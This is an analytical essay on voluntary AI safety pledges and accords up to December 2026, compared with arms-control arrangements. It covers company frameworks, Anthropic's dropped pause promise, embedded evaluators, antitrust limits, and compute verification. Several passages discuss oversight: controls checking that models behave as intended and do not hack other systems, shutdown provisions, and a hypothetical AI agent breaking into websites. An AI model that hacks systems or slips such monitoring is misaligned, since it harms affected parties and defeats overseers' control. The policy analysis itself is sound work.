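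In a pledge, signatories make a promise about their own conduct, which others can later compare with what they did. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of July 2026 is instead a petition, in which signatories ask someone else to act. A signatory who then does nothing has not broken it, and its effect depends on how others respond. A similarly titled essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, does include a pledge about his own company.

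### Military AI: one declaration and three summits

In February 2023 the US State Department published a list of best practices for military AI, which it called "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. By November, 47 states had endorsed a revised version, as Vergun (2023) reported for the Defense Department.

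AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the final text, in which the endorsing states say that senior officials should oversee the most consequential systems, and that armed forces should train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapons. The final text also leaves out the February version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

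The states promised to carry out these measures and to release "appropriate information" about how they did so, but set no date or format for the release. Only a state's own defence personnel can audit its military systems, so other governments cannot check. In March 2024 the State Department hosted a first plenary with participants from 60 countries. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 54 states had endorsed the declaration by then and were planning three working groups. There has been little public sign of activity since.

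A separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states endorsed a text there, and about the same number endorsed another in Seoul in 2024. The United States backed both. Reuters reported at the time that China backed the first, but China did not back the second. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the text, and neither the United States nor China did.

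The new joint declaration had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report, gives two explanations for the low number of signatories. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates blamed uncertainty about US-European relations. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

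Both explanations are plausible, and the summit doesn't show which is right. But Ukraine signed the principles while at war, so it can hardly have seen them as a serious obstacle to using AI in combat.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, announced their own dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents after a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026". The American text also refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

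The US and China promised only to talk and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither accepted a limit on what it builds. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither government seems to have announced a formal session of the dialogue that month. Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts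 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

Bessent described a more specific result in a television interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). These promises differ, because when an air-defence system fires at one drone, that is a military decision but hardly a major action. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

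In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their published accounts of the meeting. Without a common text or matching statements from Shenzhen, it will be hard to establish what either side promised there, let alone whether it has kept that promise.

The incident channel is also unfinished. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. The participants in the Vienna Document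 had settled comparable details, including the hours allowed for a reply, before anyone used the procedure.

### What companies promised the White House in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities and flaws, including with outside experts
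- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can do and where they fail
- study risks to society
- use AI against major problems such as climate change and disease

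The companies meant to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and the text set no penalties. The July version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Under a strict reading, a company that released nothing stronger had almost nothing to do.

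Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. For example, a company earned the point for whether it "empowers" its trust and safety team if its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 cases. They agreed on 363, and the whole group discussed the rest.

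OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, by giving its AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company scored any points for helping citizens understand the technology.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. The study gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure fits the companies' scores, since eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the other five earned a total of eight points, out of 48 available across all sixteen. But a low score does not prove poor security, because a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret.

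Some high scores are equally hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated content, but half of them received full credit because they made no audio or image models. The eight that made such models averaged 84 percent.

The scores don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the second group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. The Forum has published technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments, but its members were also the companies with the most safety staff and the most to gain from looking responsible.

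A company that breaks a public promise faces a legal risk that a government doesn't. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it has used this power against companies that broke privacy promises. But it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to keep commitments as vague as "advancing AI safety research" or "protecting children". Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments, so they still formally exist.

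### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a narrower set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to the governments taking part. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Companies set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and each framework had to explain these thresholds and how the company would keep risks below them. If a company could not do this, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

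This time outsiders could check one promise easily, because they only had to see whether a framework was online by the deadline. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025), METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, listed 12 of the 20 signatories as having published policies. The other eight included IBM, Samsung, Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

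One of the twelve, Elon Musk's company xAI, had published only a draft. The company promised a revised version within three months and released it after about six.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they arrived in Seoul, so the promise to publish required little extra work from them. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all released theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. This timing is the clearest sign in any of these pledges that a promise made companies act by a deadline. However, they only had to write a document, which is much easier than holding back a profitable model, and they set no later deadline for showing that they followed their frameworks.

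### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further than most of its competitors. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards did not keep up with the dangers of those models. Anthropic made this promise to the public and decided for itself whether the safeguards were good enough.

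The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and misuse controls to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's thresholds. But the company could rewrite the policy, and on 24 February 2026 it adopted a version that dropped the promise to pause. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It promised instead to publish safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular risk reports.

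The original promise lasted about two years and five months. Anthropic ended it by announcement and did not need the consent of any other company or government. Its reason, that holding back alone does little good if rivals carry on, resembles the one states gave for ending several moratoria. OpenAI had already added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

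These clauses make each company's restraint depend on its rivals, but they contain only half of the reciprocity that arms control negotiators used. Under SALT II, each superpower's restraint gave the other a reason to keep to the limits. A clause that lets a company go ahead when its rivals do gives them no such reason unless the company also offers to stop when they stop. Companies also know much less about one another's unreleased models than the superpowers knew about one another's missile silos, so a company that wants to go ahead can easily assume the worst about its competitors.

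The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Signatories promised not to develop a model if its risks stay too high, with no exception for a company that has fallen behind. Anthropic could still claim to comply, since each signatory decides what counts as too high.

### Evaluators, auditors and two texts in the autumn of 2026

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, soon pledged to match the commitment, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

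This exchange is the closest AI companies have come to a reciprocal unilateral measure like the nuclear pledges of 1991. How much an embedded evaluator achieves will depend on what she can see, what she can publish and who can dismiss her. Public reports in early December did not make clear whether evaluators had started work at either company.

Both companies also signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November, along with seven other companies and the leaders of nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the developers to disclosing known risks and to having ways of shutting down their models, even during training. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". This is much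 weaker than promising outsiders a permanent place inside the company. The signatories set no deadlines. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI.

Those three companies had signed another text six weeks earlier. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long without the signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

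1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

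The accord includes more checks than the 2023 commitments did, but the checks depend on the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore replace its external auditor, and the accord does not require the auditor to publish its findings. The signatories face no penalty for a breach. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In the text, printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

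The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. For the last layer, they only "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by that date.

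None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so nobody could yet say whether the companies were keeping the accord. The meeting shows that officials were still following it up after two months. A government task force created on 4 October must also report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is due at the start of February, immediately after the last deadline, but does not have to cover compliance.

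The accord has already outlasted one signatory's tenure. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, had resigned as its chief executive by 20 November, but the company still took part in the December meeting.

### What researchers promised

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. More than 2,400 individuals and 160 organisations signed at first, and others joined later. The signatories petitioned governments to pass laws against such weapons and pledged that they themselves would "neither participate in nor support" the weapons' development, manufacture, trade or use.

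The institute keeps a public list of signatories, but nobody monitors what they do. Breaches would be hard to identify in any case. A researcher who improves a drone's ability to recognise vehicles might be helping a human pilot or helping to develop a drone that doesn't need one, and her employer may not tell her which.

Google DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis, both signed the 2018 pledge. In February 2025 Google removed from its published AI principles a separate promise not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. This did not break the pledge, which is narrow enough to allow work on the many weapons that keep a human in control. But it did remove a broader commitment that would have made a breach less likely.

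Scientists who use AI to design proteins made more practical promises in March 2024. The same methods that produce new medicines might help someone design a toxin. More than 90 researchers signed at first, including David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize that year for protein design. Their most specific promise was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A laboratory needs this DNA to turn a computer design into a real protein, so screening can stop a dangerous project even after the design is finished.

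Outsiders could in principle check this promise, because every purchase leaves an invoice, but no organisation seems to have done so. The promise was also easy to keep, since many of the main suppliers already screened their orders.

The signatories also promised to support better screening, and other scientists have since made progress on it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known dangerous proteins and found that existing screening software missed many of the new versions. The software's developers then improved it, though it still missed a small share. The project began in 2023, before the pledge, so it is better evidence of shared concern than of the pledge's influence.

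### The four features in AI pledges

Many signatures on one text do not count as reciprocity in this table. The last column gives the position in early December 2026.

| Pledge | Reciprocity | Review meetings | Verification | Secretariat | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | None | One plenary, in 2024 | States audit themselves | None | In place, little visible activity |
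| REAIM texts, 2023–26 | None | Three summits | None | None | In place, fewer signatories in 2026 |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Yes | Promised for November | None | None | Announced, details missing |
| US–China understanding on military AI, 2026 | Apparently | None | None | None | Specific terms known only from the US |
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None | Outside study of public documents | None | Never cancelled, unevenly followed |
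| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | One deadline, at the Paris summit | Easy for publication, poor for conduct | None | 12 of 20 had published by March 2025 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–26 | None | None | By the company itself | None | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | OpenAI matched Anthropic | None | By the evaluators, once in place | None | Start of work unclear |
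| White House Accord, 2026 | None | Company meetings and board reviews | Auditors whom the companies choose | None | First deadline on 31 December |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | None | None fixed | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None | Signed, no deadlines |
| Pledge on autonomous weapons, 2018 | None | None | None | A non-profit keeps the list | In place, unmonitored |
| Protein design commitments, 2024 | None | Little sign of any | Possible for DNA orders, not done | None | In place, unmonitored |

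## Which features could carry over to AI pledges

Few AI pledges include any of the four features that helped arms control promises. These features could be added, but each worked only under certain conditions, which governments, frontier developers and individual researchers meet to very different degrees.

### Reciprocity with more than two players

Reciprocity worked best when two rivals limited the same thing, could see what the other was doing, and stood to lose if the other abandoned its limits. The United States and China come closest to this in AI, because each fears what the other might build. But neither can see much of the other's work, and both want to keep developing AI. For now, they could probably match each other's limits only on narrow dangers both fear, such as an AI system controlling nuclear weapons.

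In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao suggests that governments stop dismissing China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and instead ask Beijing about the details that determine whether it is credible. Washington could do the same with Xi Jinping's statement about keeping AI under human control, by asking who has to approve which decisions and answering the same question itself.

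Companies have more rivals to worry about. In March 2026 a White House official counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), and Chinese developers add to that number. Each extra participant makes a mutual promise more likely to fail. Suppose a pact ends as soon as one company leaves, and each company independently has a 90 percent chance of staying for the year. A pact between two companies then has an 81 percent chance of lasting the year, one between five has a 59 percent chance, and one between ten has a 35 percent chance.

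Anthropic nevertheless said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, in an essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Unlike the escape clauses in company safety frameworks, this conditional offer gives rivals a reason to stop. But its conditions are demanding, because several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms. Someone would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

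Reciprocity works differently for individual researchers. A researcher can't sensibly punish a colleague's breach by doing the dangerous work herself. Her main worry is that colleagues who don't sign will get ahead of her. A pledge could therefore be written to take effect only after, say, 100 people at five or more employers have signed. This would protect the first signatories but would not deter a later breach.

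### What antitrust law allows

Governments can promise one another to limit their arsenals without breaking competition law, but companies that agree to slow AI development may be breaking it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering its justification. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety. Felstead also points out that verification, duties to notify and consequences for leaving would make a pause work, but would prove that the companies had made an agreement.

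Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who pause similar models until the danger is under control. They describe four versions, which carry different legal risks on Felstead's analysis:

- Each company decides for itself, under public pressure. This raises little legal concern, but no company can count on the others.
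- The companies agree to pause together, which carries the highest risk.
- An auditor tests all the companies' models and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend if each company has a separate contract with the auditor, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- A law requires testing and pausing. The antitrust problem then largely disappears, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals.

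On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies made an illegal deal when Amodei published his essay on 12 September and his rivals publicly agreed the same day. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, but they object to companies exchanging public promises, which is how George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev made their nuclear cuts in 1991. The claim may fail, but companies have reason to fear years of litigation and triple damages.

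American officials have given companies only limited reassurance about antitrust. After Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver", Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and did not need a waiver to talk to them.

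Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement gives companies some assurance when they share technical data about cyberattacks, but may not cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors and, in February 2026, asked for comments on possible new guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a debate, still unresolved in mid-November, over whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

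Until the law is clearer, companies take less legal risk by matching one another's safety practices than by matching one another's pace. When OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had, each company remained free to decide when to release its models. That freedom probably lowers the legal risk, but it also lets both companies keep racing while they admit evaluators.

### How often reviewers would need to meet

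Yearly meetings suited weapons that changed slowly. The MTCR's members still use thresholds from the 1980s, and large drones didn't put serious pressure on those thresholds for about three decades. AI changes much faster. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks an AI system can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold between yearly meetings.

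| Time between meetings | Growth if the doubling time is 4 months | Growth if it is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 8-fold |

At the faster rate, the length of task a model can do, measured by how long it would take a person, grows from one hour to eight between one yearly meeting and the next. After two years, it reaches 64 hours, or eight working days. Reviewers would have to meet about every ten weeks to keep growth between meetings to 50 percent.

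METR measures only one kind of ability, so its trend does not show that AI becomes eight times as dangerous in a year. Anthropic acknowledges that the trend may slow. Even at half the speed, participants in a yearly review would face much more capable systems each time. Amodei wrote that early policy steps on AI were "at least a year out of step" with the technology's progress.

Officials can meet every ten weeks, though ministers won't. COCOM's delegates met weekly, and before the pandemic MTCR members met every month in Paris between plenaries. Governments could let technical experts revise definitions and thresholds every two or three months and leave political disputes to a yearly meeting.

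They would also need a rule for what happens when the experts can't agree. One option is the automatic expiry that an American panel proposed for COCOM's lists, which tended to become too strict. A limit on the computing power used to train a model instead becomes too loose, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less computing. Participants could therefore agree to halve the limit every year unless they all vote to keep it. A government that wanted looser rules could then not get them just by blocking a decision.

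For companies, reviewing a pledge after certain events, such as a failed safety test or the completion of a more capable model, matters more than reviewing it on a fixed schedule. Each company could hold these reviews separately with its outside evaluator, so that competitors don't exchange release plans. A yearly review may be enough for researchers who promise to avoid a particular kind of work, since a description of an activity usually goes out of date more slowly than a threshold for what models can do.

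### What outsiders can check

Verification worked in arms control when a promise limited something large or loud, such as a missile silo or an underground explosion. The closest equivalent in AI is a large data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

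The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think others cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to track. Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

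Research on new algorithms is even harder to observe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed around half of these advances with fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent, an amount of hardware that Scher considers effectively undetectable. Researchers would still need more chips to learn which ideas work in large models, and inspectors at a monitored data centre could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code.

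| What a pledge might limit | How others could check | How well this works today |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a large, declared data centre | Inspectors, sensors, records kept by the chips | People could start soon, but the devices need more research |
| A hidden data centre above 10 megawatts | Satellites, power records, chip sales | Fairly well, unless the owner conceals it |
| A much smaller hidden site | Chip tracking, informants | Poorly |
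| Publication of a safety policy | Reading it | Well |
| A company's internal use of its models | Embedded evaluators, whistleblowers | Depends on their access |
| New algorithms or a researcher's private work | Colleagues, interviews | Very poorly |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A government hiding a violation could probably evade these until engineers develop them much further. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recent method for gathering raw evidence of how a group of chips is used, but the method does not establish whether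 a declared use complies with the rules.

The other three methods (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies) rely on people. If ten people know of a breach and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. This is better than a satellite's chance of detecting a small site. However, whoever runs a secret project will choose loyal staff, so the real chance could be much lower.

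Evaluators embedded in AI companies are the nearest equivalent of arms inspectors. Scher compares full-time auditors with the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas evaluators under a voluntary pledge can stay only as long as the company lets them. If a company removed its evaluators, that would at least be visible, as Russia's failure to answer questions under the Vienna Document was.

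### A secretariat and its budget

A secretariat needs participants who want it to keep records and a budget that no single participant can easily block. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run a system for monitoring AI chips. For a modest pledge between governments, one foreign ministry could keep the documents and host meetings, as France's does for the MTCR. UNIDIR could provide research and a neutral place to talk. Because UNIDIR depends on voluntary funding, no single state could veto its whole budget, but donors influence what it can do. Norway, for example, supports the programme that produced Bidgood and Revill's study.

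The Frontier Model Forum could keep a register of pledges and collect reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already used it to share information about Chinese competitors they suspect of copying their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But the Forum would be a poor judge of compliance, because several of the companies it would judge founded it. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies want neutral, government-backed checks that hold all of them to the same rules at the same time.

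Companies could pay several years' fees in advance into a fund with an independent board, which would choose the evaluators. A company that disliked an evaluator's report could still leave, but it could not immediately cut the evaluator's salary. Researchers need much less money, and a university or scientific society could host one or two staff with funding from a foundation.

### Copying the interdiction model for cybersecurity

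Governments can also coordinate without a central body, as the Proliferation Security Initiative shows. Hollis and Waxman (2017), in *Promoting International Cybersecurity Cooperation*, asked whether that model could work for cybersecurity after a group of UN experts failed to agree on a report that year. They wanted to copy how the initiative is organised, rather than have governments intercept malicious software as they intercept missile parts.

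They liked that a few states could start with a political promise and let others join later. More skilled countries could do more of the work, and each government could act under its own law, on its own territory, or with another government's consent. Participants could also interpret the common principles somewhat differently and drop methods that did not work. For example, the initiative's founders first focused on ships at sea and later found port inspections more productive.

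Hollis and Waxman warned that other countries might view an American-led group as a tool of American power, and that China might form a rival group. They also noted that governments disagreed much more about how international law applied to cyberattacks than about whether a navy could board a foreign ship. They therefore advised participants to focus on enforcing national laws within their own territory.

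Their proposal fits some AI problems well. Suppose an AI agent runs on servers in one country and breaks into computers in another. Participating governments could have agreed in advance whom to call, what evidence to send and when the host country may shut down the servers. They could use similar procedures against chip smugglers. But the Proliferation Security Initiative does not limit its participants' own weapons, and a similar arrangement would do little to stop a government or company from building a dangerous model itself.

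### A researchers' pledge, rewritten

Suppose that 200 researchers have signed a one-sentence pledge not to work on "uncontrolled self-improving AI". The phrase is so vague that nearly any signatory could claim to be keeping the pledge. Its organisers could strengthen it in four steps:

1. They define the work. Signatories promise not to build or run a system in which an AI model starts training another model unless a named person has approved that training run. The pledge exempts runs of fewer than 10^21 calculations, so that students can still do small experiments.
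2. Each signatory sends in a signed report once a year. She states whether she has done such work, whether anyone has asked her to, and how she decided any borderline cases.
3. Two staff members collect the reports, send reminders and publish a list of who has replied.
4. Any signatory may put a written question to another through the staff, who give her 30 days to answer. Nobody has to answer more than three questions a year. She may say that her employer's confidentiality rules prevent an answer, but the staff publish the number of such replies.

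If we assume the staff would cost $250,000 a year, each signatory's share would be $1,250. Most wouldn't want to pay that much themselves, so the pledge would need a sponsor.

| Addition | Other costs | What it still could not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Precise scope | Months of argument, some lost signatories, regular updates | Work just under the limit, or a person who approves every run without looking |
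| Yearly report | About an hour each, or 200 hours in all | A signatory who lies |
| Small staff | Dependence on a sponsor | Secret work, since the staff cannot inspect a laboratory |
| Right to question | Time, disputes with employers, possible harassment | Refusals on grounds of confidentiality |

The exemption shows how difficult the first step is. Researchers used fewer than about 10^21 calculations to develop half of the advances in the study that Scher cites. A limit below that would cover more of this work, but also many harmless projects, and nobody could check most of what it covered.

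Scher regards signed statements from several employees as inexpensive but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. He compares them with the financial statements that American executives must certify, where signing falsely can bring criminal penalties. The only penalty for a false report under this pledge would be damage to the signatory's reputation. Even so, someone who would gradually and quietly take up forbidden work may hesitate to sign a false statement about it. The yearly report would also show when several people at one company had been asked to do such work, if they felt free to say so.

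The lawsuit of September 2026 gives the organisers another reason to be precise. A promise by employees of rival companies to slow down AI in general could become evidence in an antitrust case. A pledge not to use one unsafe method, which university researchers could also sign, is probably easier to defend.

None of these steps would bind people who never signed, so an employer could assign the work to one of them or to an AI system. Scher expects AI systems to do much of AI research within several years. If that happens, a promise by researchers would cover a shrinking share of the work.

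### Objections to the comparison with arms control

Unlike states, companies can be bought or go bankrupt, and their best staff can leave for a competitor. Shareholders may also object if a company gives up profitable work. These are good reasons to doubt that a pact between companies alone would last for decades. But companies are also subject to national law in a way that states are not, so if a company pledge worked well in practice, a government could write it into law, as governments did with their promises on exports.

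AI also has far more uses than a missile. A government that stops nuclear tests gives up little else, but a limit on powerful models might also hold back medicine or ordinary software. COCOM's members faced a milder form of this problem with computers and machine tools, and dealt with it by listing specific products. AI pledges could similarly cover specific acts, such as letting a model start its own training runs. This is only a partial solution. Baker and colleagues stress that even if everyone can verify a technical rule, someone still has to show that it reduces the danger.

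The most serious objection is that AI development has not levelled off. Bidgood and Revill think rivals are more likely to match a unilateral step when they are at similar stages of modernisation, and AI companies are still competing for the lead. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. American companies and policymakers also fear that China would take the lead if they slowed down alone.

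The SALT II limits show that rivals can restrain themselves while still building new weapons, if the limits leave both sides room to modernise. For AI, that suggests rules on how companies build and test their models, with no limit on the models' capabilities. Companies are more likely to keep such pledges because they give up less by doing so, but for the same reason the pledges may not prevent what the signatories fear most.

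A short-lived pledge can still have some value. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Rabia Akhtar draws on the experience of India and Pakistan to argue that unilateral steps may help by buying time, even if they never lead to a negotiated agreement. A stricter AI agreement would need the monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe, and engineers could use that time to build and test them.
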